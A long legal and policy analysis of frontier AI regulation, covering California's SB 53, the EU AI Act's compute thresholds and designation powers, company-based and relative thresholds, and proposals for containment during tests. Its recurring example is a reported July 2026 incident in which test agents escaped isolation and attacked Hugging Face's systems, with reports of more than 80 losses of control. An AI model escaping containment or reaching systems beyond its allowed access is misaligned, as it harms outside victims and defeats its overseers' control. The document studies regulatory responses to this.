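SB 53 imposes some duties before release. A large frontier developer's published safety framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, the state's public-records law does not apply to these assessments.

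OpenAI was therefore subject to the law in July, and so was its pre-release model if it had passed 10^26 operations. But the quarterly summary covers risk assessments, not events. A company could truthfully report in early July that it considered the risk low, see its agents break out a week later, and not have to file another summary until October. Since the summaries are confidential, outsiders can't compare what a company predicted with what happened.

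### The dispute over the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, concludes that internal research models and pre-market tests are generally outside the Act, so it may not cover incidents in test environments. He expects the EU's Digital Services Act to help little, because it hardly applies to an internal model that is not part of a regulated platform or search engine.

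The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception probably doesn't apply here. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the laboratory.

Other parts of the Act support a wider reading. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its marketing or use. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or knowing that it will, which can be long before release. Recital 97 excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that some internal uses do count. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code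 the company merged in May 2026. If an unreleased model did that much work on a product for European customers, one could reasonably call that work essential.

Defenders of the narrow reading can answer that Article 55 binds only providers, and that a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. The reference to development may then mean only that the company must look back at how it built a model it has since released. In addition, recitals help courts interpret the Act but create no duties of their own. For an entirely new model that nobody outside the company uses, the narrow reading fits the definitions better.

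The July test is a harder case, partly because only one of the two models was unreleased. If OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 on the EU market, the exemption for pre-market testing would not cover further tests of it. The pre-release model might also have been in scope, because under the Commission's lifecycle rule, a new version that shares its first training run with a model already on the market could count as that same model. OpenAI has not published enough about the pre-release model for outsiders to tell whether the rule applies.

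Even for a model within its scope, the Act requires a report only after a "serious incident", which it defines by results such as death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. Lawyers could dispute whether the break-in at Hugging Face seriously harmed property. As in California, a near miss may not count, however much it reveals about the model.

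Britain has no statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation to test models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that this does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents.

### Starting earlier

A law could impose duties at any of several earlier points. The table assumes that the July models met whatever test of size or ability the law used.

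| Duties begin at | What the rule would have caught in July 2026 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Both models, before the test began | Preparation for runs that may fail or never lead to a product |
| First internal use, leaving out tests | A model only if staff already used it for other work | Slower research inside the company |
| First internal use, including tests | Both models, before the test began | Secure facilities for every evaluation |
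| First access to outside networks | The breakout, if someone noticed it | Very many routine cases |
| Transfer of weights | Nothing that the public accounts describe | Burden on open-weight developers and the researchers who rely on them |

The start of training is the easiest moment to identify, and SB 53 already uses it to decide who is a frontier developer. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have gone further by requiring developers, before training began, to have a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. Pho reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. Signing it might have helped, but a shutdown switch works only if someone knows when to use it, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

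A duty this early can't depend on test results, but it can require security against theft and a plan for what follows. The cost depends mostly on whether the developer has to wait for approval. In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. A compulsory wait of that length would be expensive for a company racing its rivals, whereas a notification would cost very little. Either requirement would rarely affect university researchers if the law applied only to very large runs.

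First internal use is harder to define, because a model already runs constantly during reinforcement learning. A sensible definition might be the first day the developer lets the model do work other than its own training and testing. Anthropic has announced something similar, an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. A company that did this for four models a year would spend 56 days unable to use its newest model for this research, though it could keep using the previous one.

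A rule like this would not have prevented the July incident, which happened during a test. It might lead to more tests, since waiting periods exist partly to leave time for them. A law that covered tests could not sensibly require evidence of safety first, because the tests produce that evidence, but it could require containment, with secure isolation from outside networks, live monitoring, and a person on duty who can stop the run. Biological laboratories follow similar containment rules for dangerous organisms, whether or not anyone plans to sell a product. A containment rule fits the July failure most closely, because it would have required precautions before the agents ran. It would heavily burden small evaluators and university groups unless the law limited it to models above a capability filter, or to tests that run with reduced safeguards.

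Access to outside networks seems like a natural trigger for a developer's duties, since the harm in July began when the agents reached those networks. A rule that applied when a developer gave a model internet access would have missed the agents, because OpenAI had tried to keep them isolated. The rule would have covered them if it applied whenever a model reached an outside system, but only from the moment of the breakout. By then it could only require the developer to stop the run and report it.

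A report might still arrive too late to help the victim. The California review would shorten the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The attack lasted about 60 hours, so if OpenAI had immediately noticed the agents' first contact with Hugging Face and used the full 48 hours, the report would have arrived with about 12 hours of the attack left. A separate duty to warn the victim immediately would have been more useful to Hugging Face.

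Network access is also too common to justify heavy duties on its own, since many useful agents browse the web or call outside software every day. Even a rule limited to unauthorised access could produce a lot of paperwork. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents are self-reported and are not confirmed attacks, but a duty to report each one would have produced more than 80 reports from a single company. A state agency with technical staff could handle that many, but an agency without them probably couldn't.

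A rule on the transfer of weights would address a different danger. It would apply when a copy of the model leaves the developer's control through publication, sharing with a partner, or theft. None of the accounts of the July incident describes weights leaving OpenAI, so the rule would have added nothing there. It makes most sense for open-weight models, because publication is the last point at which anyone can prevent misuse of every later copy. The rule would barely affect developers of closed models if the law exempted ordinary transfers to the cloud companies that host those models. But it would be the most demanding duty for open-weight developers, and researchers who can't afford to train large models depend on what those developers publish.

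A law can use several of these moments and require more at each. It could require developers to give notice and protect the model against theft from the start of training, contain it before its first test with tools, publish documentation at deployment, and provide the strictest evidence of safety before anyone publishes the weights. But each duty also needs a rule about which models it applies to. If the July models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, California's duties for frontier models would not have covered them, even if every duty had begun on the first day of training.

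## Thresholds based on the company, or on the current frontier

A law that covered OpenAI as a company could apply to everything it did in July 2026 without anyone counting the operations behind the two models. The three American states already consider a company's size, but only once it has a model above 10^26 operations. Lawmakers could also keep a compute threshold and write a formula that adjusts it. Either method might keep a law's scope useful for longer without an official having to revise it.

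### Covering the company

Dean Ball, who criticised compute thresholds in 2024, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It counts only spending on models trained on broad data and intended to have general abilities comparable to human thinking, so a drug company with a billion-dollar programme for predicting protein shapes would presumably be exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration, and say a law could count spending on compute alone or combine several tests.

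Their main claim is that much of the risk lies in what a developer does as a whole. A company might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful models, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Neither failure is a property of any model. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a company might have a very capable agent that knows nothing about making pathogens and a weak model that knows a good deal about it. Both could pass if the law only required each model to be examined separately.

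Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. American law mostly regulates drugs one product at a time, because what a drug maker does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill riskier. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. AI developers seem closer to banks. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's isolation of its test environment failed, and counting training operations would not have revealed that weakness.

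Covering the company also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model, a question that takes up much of the European Commission's guidelines. A covered company could report at regular intervals on new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it trains, stores or runs. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

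The proposal should age better than a compute threshold because leading companies seldom respond to an efficiency gain by spending less. A company that learns to train the same model with a third of the compute will usually train a better one with the same budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect lawmakers to change a spending threshold much less often than a compute threshold, and to see more easily when a change is due. That is plausible, but spending thresholds go out of date too. A company that spends $125 million a year today and doubles its spending every year will reach $1 billion in three years, when the leaders may be spending many times that.

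### Revenue, spending and the calendar

California, New York and Illinois use revenue instead, reserving their heavier duties for companies that took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford a compliance department, but a weak guide to how dangerous their systems are. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* calls the Illinois bill not particularly burdensome, partly because it covers only the largest developers, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

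Revenue is easy to verify from a company's accounts, but a threshold based on it can take effect late. Suppose a company's revenue is $300 million in 2026, and its 2027 revenue passes $500 million at the end of March. California will not class it as large until January 2028, nine months later, and it may release several models in between. A laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing will never be classed as large, however much it spends.

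A spending test covers that laboratory, and counting planned spending reduces the delay. But the company writes its own plan, so a developer that budgets $990 million and spends $1.2 billion would not be covered until the following year, unless the regulator could show that it had always meant to spend more.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in summer 2026, uses a rolling total of spending. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis, every developer with a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would also need a safety framework, a yearly independent audit and registration. A third class covers very large developers. A new company spending $50 million a month would meet the spending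 condition after 20 months, but would never meet a test of $1 billion in a calendar year. However, the $50 million revenue condition again excludes a laboratory with no customers.

A developer that spends $1.8 billion a year could try to avoid any of these tests by splitting into three companies that spend $600 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks. Banking regulators ask whether firms are under common control, labour law asks whether they operate as one enterprise, and courts can sometimes hold owners responsible for a company's obligations. So few companies are at the frontier that a sham split would be obvious. This seems right for shams, but a genuine partnership is harder to handle, for example if three independent companies each pay a third of the cost of a shared model. The law would need a rule for combining the spending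 of partners in a joint project, as well as that of affiliates.

The most serious objection to thresholds based on the company is that they could miss an efficient laboratory with little money. At the price Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. A laboratory could pay for that and spend another $140 million on staff and experiments with a total budget of only $210 million. In a working paper, Caputo (2025) explains that regulators have been able to concentrate on a few large companies because progress came from scaling up pre-training, which takes resources that regulators can track. He sees increasing evidence that this period is ending, with serious consequences for rules that assume it will continue.

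Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of this. They say that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, covering the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough. They do not have "any very good answer" for the rest. Their proposal is therefore much better suited to a law meant to monitor the most advanced developers than to one meant to cover every model that reaches a fixed level of dangerous ability.

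They also discuss a compromise in which the law would cover all of a developer's activity if any one of its models exceeded 10^26 operations or cost at least $100 million in compute. That would have covered OpenAI's tests in July if any OpenAI model had qualified, even if the two models in the tests had not. It would still miss a developer whose best models all fell below both thresholds.

### Anthropic's 10^25 proposal

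When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, lowers the compute line tenfold and adds a test of company size. Anthropic (2026) proposes that federal duties apply to a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
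- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The spending alternative covers well-funded laboratories that have no customers, which the state laws never class as large. Counting only revenue from AI makes the test narrower. If a retailer trained a model above 10^26 operations, its grocery sales would count under SB 53 but not under Anthropic's test. However, AI revenue is harder to identify than total revenue. A company whose search engine puts AI answers beside advertisements would have to decide how much of its advertising income comes from AI.

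Anthropic also says a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models take less compute to train. It wants a government agency to review the criteria for which developers are covered at least once a year.

In October 2026 Politico reported that the company had taken a draft bill to members of Congress. A spokesperson said that the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day. In a post reproduced in part in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

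He returned to the subject on 30 November, arguing that compliance would burden smaller firms and independent developers, while richer rivals could absorb the cost more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He also pointed out that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models.

This would be a strong objection to a threshold based on compute alone. A training run of 10^25 operations cost only about $7 million at the 2024 price, which many start-ups can afford. But under the framework, a start-up that trains such a model and earns $30 million a year has no duties. Its largest competitors have to pay for outside evaluators and publish a risk report every six months, so the fixed costs give the start-up an advantage.

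The large-developer condition therefore answers most of Sacks's objection, provided that the draft bill contains it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes the condition to the framework and does not say whether the draft repeats it. The draft probably does, because Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described it as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. thezvi reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

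Sacks did say "eventually", which makes his case stronger. Adjusted for 3% annual inflation, the $500 million threshold would rise to only about $546 million in three years. A software company whose $100 million in AI revenue doubled every year would pass it within that time. The company would no longer be small, but its models might be far behind the frontier, and it would have the same duties as a company with a hundred times its revenue. Lighter duties for companies just above the threshold, modelled on the FRONTIER Act's classes, would reduce this problem. "Most of Silicon Valley" is still a large exaggeration, because most technology companies will not train a model with 10^25 operations.

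His comparison with 10^27 also looks weaker now. Four days after he made it, Sam McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26, so the proposed line is less than a factor of ten below those models.

Supporters of stricter regulation attacked the draft for other reasons. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Ramakrishnan calling it "astonishingly bad". The critics it quotes mostly object that the draft overrides state laws and sets a high bar for halting a model, and Cimino's reply does not list the compute threshold among the main criticisms. But one of those quoted, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, says the draft gives the government almost no power to write rules. If he is right, the yearly review that the framework recommends might not be able to change anything, and the 10^25 threshold would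 stay in force until Congress amended it.

### A fraction of the largest run

A formula can raise a compute threshold without a new vote. The simplest is

T(t) = k × L(t)

where T(t) is the threshold at time t, L(t) is the largest training run anyone has completed so far, and k is a fraction that the legislature chooses. If k is one tenth and the largest run took 10^27 operations, the threshold is 10^26. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the threshold will be 4 × 10^26 after one year and 1.6 × 10^27 after two.

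Kumar and Manning, who forecast that more and more models will cross fixed thresholds, also studied this kind of rule, which they call a *frontier-connected threshold*. In their example, a regulator would look up the largest existing model every three months and cover any model trained in the next three months that was at least a tenth as large. Developers would then know that the threshold would stay the same for those three months.

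They forecast how many new models such a rule would cover each year. The medians are below, and the brackets show the range that contains 90% of their simulations.

| Covers models within | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of about 3 of the largest | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
| A factor of 10 | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
| A factor of about 32 | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |

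A steady 14 to 16 models a year would suit a small agency well. However, the steadiness comes mostly from the assumptions. About 90% of each year's training compute goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest run takes a share s of the year's training compute, and the average model in this group is a times as big as the largest, the number of models is roughly

n ≈ 0.9 / (s × a)

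For example, n is 15 when s = 0.15 and a = 0.4. The total amount of compute cancels out, so n stays the same however fast the industry grows. It changes if one company pulls far ahead (a larger s) or if many companies train models of similar size (a smaller s).

The actual counts vary more from year to year than the forecast does. In the data Kumar and Manning used, 7 models came within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Their method gave medians of 12, 9, 9 and 9 for those years. All four actual counts fell within its 90% ranges, but an agency that hired staff for 15 models a year could easily get half or twice that many.

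### What a relative line loses

A relative rule stops covering models that are still as dangerous as before. In the earlier example of a model that can give expert help with a biological weapon, the compute needed for that ability and the threshold both start at 10^26 operations. A year later, training efficiency has tripled and the largest run has quadrupled, so the ability takes 3.3 × 10^25 operations and the threshold is 4 × 10^26. The threshold is now 12 times the compute needed, and after two years it is 144 times. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. For this ability, the risk doesn't depend on the model's position relative to the frontier. The EU's relative definition of high-impact capabilities has a similar weakness.

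A law could continue to cover a model once it has met the threshold. The original developer would keep its duties, but a newcomer whose model reached the same ability a year later would still fall below the threshold.

The rule also depends on the size of the largest run, which companies keep secret. The regulator needs to know that figure, and every other developer needs to know the threshold. If the law sets the threshold at one tenth of the largest run and the regulator publishes a threshold of 1.3 × 10^26, anyone can work out that the largest run took 1.3 × 10^27. Rounding the figure or publishing it late would protect the secret a little but make the threshold less accurate. Outside estimates are a poor substitute. When Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put a true threshold of 10^26 as low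 as 4.5 × 10^25 or as high as 2.2 × 10^26. The company with the largest run may also be in a country whose government will not share the figure.

One company's decision also changes the duties of all the others. A very large run raises the threshold even if the developer wasted much of the compute or used it for a video generator. The law would have to specify whether such runs count towards L, and developers near the threshold would have a strong incentive to argue that they do.

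Most importantly, the largest run may not produce the most capable model. If leading models take about 10^27 operations, as Sacks said, a one-tenth rule would set its threshold at 10^26. By McCandlish's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that, so the rule would miss some frontier models from the day it took effect.

### Scheduled reductions and capability indexes

A legislature worried about a fixed danger could instead lower the threshold over time. The statute could set it at 10^26 and cut it to a third of its value every year, to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. Developers would know the threshold years ahead, and nobody would have to disclose a training run.

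The schedule depends on an accurate guess about efficiency. If methods improve sixfold a year, a dangerous model will take only 4.6 × 10^23 operations to train after three years, and the threshold will be eight times too high. If they improve more slowly than threefold, the law will cover models that do not yet have the dangerous ability. In either case the number of covered models grows very quickly, because the threshold falls while training runs get bigger. With runs growing fourfold a year, the ratio of the largest run to the threshold grows 12-fold each year. A scheduled reduction is therefore hard to defend without something like Anthropic's size condition to exempt small developers, but that condition would also exempt small developers whose models have the dangerous ability.

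A threshold based on a capability index, which combines many test results into one score, avoids the need to guess about efficiency. Suppose the best model scores 160 and the law covers every model within 10 points of the best score. An efficient or distilled model is covered on the same terms as an expensive one. But if the best score rises by 15 points a year, a model that was the world's best will no longer be covered eight months later, even though its abilities haven't changed.

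The legislature could instead fix the threshold at the best score on the day the law passes, much as the May 2024 version of SB 1047 compared models with those of 2024. A fixed threshold continues to cover dangerous models, but it also covers more ordinary ones every year. Either version also has the usual problems of test scores. A composite score adds another, because a model that is excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else may get an average result.

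### Three rules and four developers

Four hypothetical companies show how differently these rules can work. Company A leads the market. Company B is a small laboratory with unusually efficient methods, and its model is as good at hacking as A's. Company C sells office software and has trained a model that summarises documents. Company D is a start-up that published the weights of a model two years ago. D's model is no longer impressive, but an attacker could still find it very useful.

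A's largest run took 2 × 10^27 operations, so a one-tenth rule sets the threshold at 2 × 10^26.

| Company | Largest run | Yearly AI revenue | 10^26 alone | One tenth of the largest run | 10^25 plus $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^27 | $30 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B | 6 × 10^25 | $40 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| C | 2 × 10^25 | $2 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
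| D | 3 × 10^26 | $80 million | Covered | Covered until A's next run | Not covered |

If A's next run takes 8 × 10^27 operations, the relative threshold rises to 8 × 10^26 and no longer covers D, although nothing about D or its model has changed. The rule with a revenue condition exempts D from the start and covers C, whose model is probably the least dangerous of the four. A legislature could cover any company that falls under at least one of the rules, but that would still miss B.

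Anthropic's spending alternative would cover B only if the laboratory spent more than $1 billion a year on research, which is possible for a company with rich investors. A compute threshold that started at 10^26 and fell to a third of its previous value each year would cover B within a year and C within two. A capability index would cover B's model if the index measured hacking well, but only after someone had tested the model.

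## The European Union's power to amend thresholds and designate models

All four of these companies trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, so if they offer those models in Europe, the EU's AI Act presumes that each model carries systemic risk. The presumption covers B, the efficient laboratory that the other rules miss, and C, whose document summariser is probably harmless. The Act allows C to argue for an exemption, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, to designate dangerous models that took less compute. The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure without a new law.

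### The test behind the number

The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) of the Act, repeated in *Recital 111*, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Under *Article 51*, the Commission assesses them with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities, which the developer can rebut.

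Read literally, the test for high-impact capabilities covers far fewer models than the presumption, so most of the breadth of the EU's rule comes from the compute threshold. Suppose the best model scores 160 on a capability index and three others score 158, 150 and 140, all trained with more than 10^25 operations. The first has high-impact capabilities by definition, and the second probably does too, because such scores are imprecise. The other two do not match the most advanced model on any ordinary reading, but the presumption still covers them.

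The definition also gives no date for the comparison, so it's unclear whether a model that was among the best in 2025 still qualifies in 2027. Nor is it clear whether a model has to match the leaders at everything or only in one area, such as hacking. And the word "recorded" might exclude the abilities of models that companies have never released.

### A model above 10^25

Suppose company C reserves chips on 1 February 2027 for a 60-day training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, starting on 1 March. Under Article 52, C must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement, or of learning that it will. The deadline is 15 February if reserving the chips counts as learning this, but mid-April if C may wait until the run passes 10^25 operations, around the end of March.

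The earlier date fits the Act better. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points to a recital saying that developers should know in advance whether they will cross the threshold, because they have to allocate compute at the outset of training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose setting the notification point at the moment a developer commits resources to pre-training. They also want the Commission to clarify how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold.

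With its notification, C may submit arguments that its model should not count. Article 52 sets a high bar, requiring C to substantiate that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer has to base its case on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Maldonado describes the same option as showing that the model is inferior to the most advanced ones. C could therefore compare its summariser with leading models on tests of hacking or biology, but it presumably could not rely on its terms of service or on filters that block dangerous requests.

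However, C has to notify before training starts, when there is no model to test, and Article 52 provides for arguments only "with its notification". C could offer forecasts based on smaller models, but scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than its abilities. It could presumably send test results later, but the article does not oblige the Commission to consider them.

The article also doesn't give the Commission a deadline for its answer. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it must reject them, and the model is then treated as having systemic risk. C would be wise to assume that the heavier duties apply while it waits, since under Article 51, a model has that status as soon as it meets the test.

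The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Developers that distil other companies' models could use the list to check whether those models are classified as having systemic risk.

Article 52 lets developers ask the Commission to reassess a model only if the Commission designated it by an individual decision. They must wait six months after that decision and give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission refuses, they must wait six months from the refusal before asking again.

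C has no such right under the article's wording, because the presumption brought its model into scope and the Commission only rejected its arguments. This is hard to justify, because a formula is cruder than an examination by the Commission, yet only a model that the Commission examined and singled out has a formal way out.

### A model below 10^25

The distilled student model from the earlier example took 5 × 10^24 operations to train. If its teacher processed only a small part of the training text, the total stays below the EU threshold and no presumption applies.

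Its developer could still have a duty to notify, because the duty in Article 52 depends on whether the model has high-impact capabilities, and the compute figure is only one way to establish that. If the student matches the most advanced models, the developer must notify. But the Act sets no benchmark score for a match, so a developer that wants to stay out of scope can easily conclude that its model falls a little short.

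The alternative is designation. The Commission may decide that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models that meet the main test. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria that it must take into account:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
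- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses in the EU
- the number of registered end users

The first three criteria mostly measure what went into the model, so they would understate the importance of a distilled model. The Commission would have to base a designation on the evaluations, which it could do because the annex gives the criteria no weights and sets no minimum for any of them. That flexibility makes the power useful for covering efficiently trained models, but it also makes it hard for a developer to predict whether a model will be designated.

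Reach is the only criterion with a numerical threshold. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A mediocre model built into an accounting program could reach that number quickly. Recital 111 suggests that reach alone might be enough for systemic risk, but the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced models. The presumption covers only this criterion, so the Commission would still have to find that the model's overall impact was equivalent to that of the most advanced models. Designating the accounting program's model would be a poor use of the power even if a court allowed it.

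### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can start a designation on its own initiative or after a *qualified alert* from the Act's scientific panel. Article 90 allows the panel to send an alert to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must identify a contact at the developer and set out the facts and reasons.

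The panel therefore needs only a reasoned suspicion, which is sensible because outside scientists rarely have access to a company's internal data. After informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit, the Commission may use its powers of investigation to get that data and assess the alert. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* also describes investigations as a possible follow-up. But Article 90 does not oblige the Commission to investigate, or to explain publicly why it has not.

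The panel has 60 members, most of them academics, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of two years. No more than three may come from any one country. The members include Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported their appointment on 2 June 2026, ten months after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply.

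The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The agenda also included recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and how well people can monitor models. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, updated on 5 November, reports the meeting but mentions no alert. An alert would matter most for a model that nobody has notified to the Commission. It would not necessarily have changed much for OpenAI, whose leading public models are probably already above the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

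### How the Commission can change the number

Article 51 provides that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act changes or supplements parts of a law, and the Commission adopts it under a power given by that law. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission may also add benchmarks and indicators, and Article 52 separately lets it update the criteria in Annex XIII.

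Pinsent Masons reads the Commission's power to amend the thresholds as a statutory duty to update them when necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that where a law sets no date for such measures, the Commission can decide when to adopt them. Both descriptions are accurate. The Act contains no deadline and no figure, such as a number of covered models, that would show when an update has become necessary, so it would be hard to prove that the Commission was late.

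The threshold could also move in either direction, since efficiency gains are a reason to lower it and larger training runs are a reason to raise it. In its published questions and answers, the European Commission says it aims to continue to "single out the most advanced models" and could adjust the threshold or add others. That aim suggests the Commission would rather raise the threshold than lower it.

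If the threshold were raised to 10^26 operations, company C would no longer need an exemption. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026 would fall from 77 to 24. But company B's model, which is as good at hacking as the market leader's, would also drop out, because it took only 6 × 10^25 operations to train. If Sam McCandlish's account is right, so would most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

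The Commission could then bring B back by designation. Combining a high threshold with individual decisions below it is better than using either alone, because the threshold covers the obvious cases and leaves officials only the unusual ones. But developers have to notify the Commission only about models above the threshold, so each time it rises, the Commission has to find more models for itself. Keeping a simple notification duty at 10^25 and applying the heavier duties only at 10^26 could avoid much of this problem, but the Act currently attaches both to the same classification, and separating them would probably take a new law.

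### Three months to object

*Article 97* sets out how Parliament and the Council (the governments of the member states) control the power. Before the Commission adopts a delegated act, it must consult experts from every member state. It then notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time, and the act enters into force only if neither objects within three months. Either can extend this period by another three months, and the act can enter into force sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

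If the Commission notified a new threshold on 1 March 2027, it could take effect at the start of June, or at the start of September after an extension. A six-month delay is tolerable even in this field. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 1.7 in six months, and if the largest training run grows fourfold a year, it doubles in that time. Both changes are small compared with the gap between the threshold and the largest runs, which may already be a hundredfold.

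Either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, but neither can amend it. They can also revoke the whole power at any time, although acts already in force remain valid. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before the end, by about the start of November 2028.

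Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties, a law may let the Commission change only the law's *non-essential* elements. The legislators must decide the essential elements themselves and define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power. Objecting to a change or revoking the power requires a majority of all Parliament's members, counting those absent, or a qualified majority in the Council.

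Moving the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 is very probably within this limit. Recital 111 calls the figure an initial one that should change over time, so the legislators plainly did not regard the number itself as essential. However, the Commission could not change the definition of high-impact capabilities from a comparison with the most advanced models to, say, a fixed list of dangerous abilities, because the definition is in Article 3, which Article 97 does not list among the provisions the Commission may amend. It probably could not add an exemption for companies with low revenue either, because Article 51(3) concerns the thresholds for models and does not mention the size of the developer.

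A threshold for inference compute would be harder to justify. The recital describes training compute as compute used before deployment, so a developer could argue that counting the compute used to answer users would create a new kind of test rather than update the old one. It would be legally safer for the Commission to add a benchmark that lets models use a large amount of compute per answer, because the power expressly covers benchmarks.

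### What the Commission had used by December 2026

There is little public evidence that the Commission had used any of these powers over scope by December 2026. Its online copy of Article 51 still gave the threshold as 10^25 in late November. No designation, qualified alert or official list of models with systemic risk is publicly known. It is harder to tell whether the Commission has accepted a developer's arguments for an exemption, because Article 52 requires it to publish the models in scope but not its decisions on those arguments.

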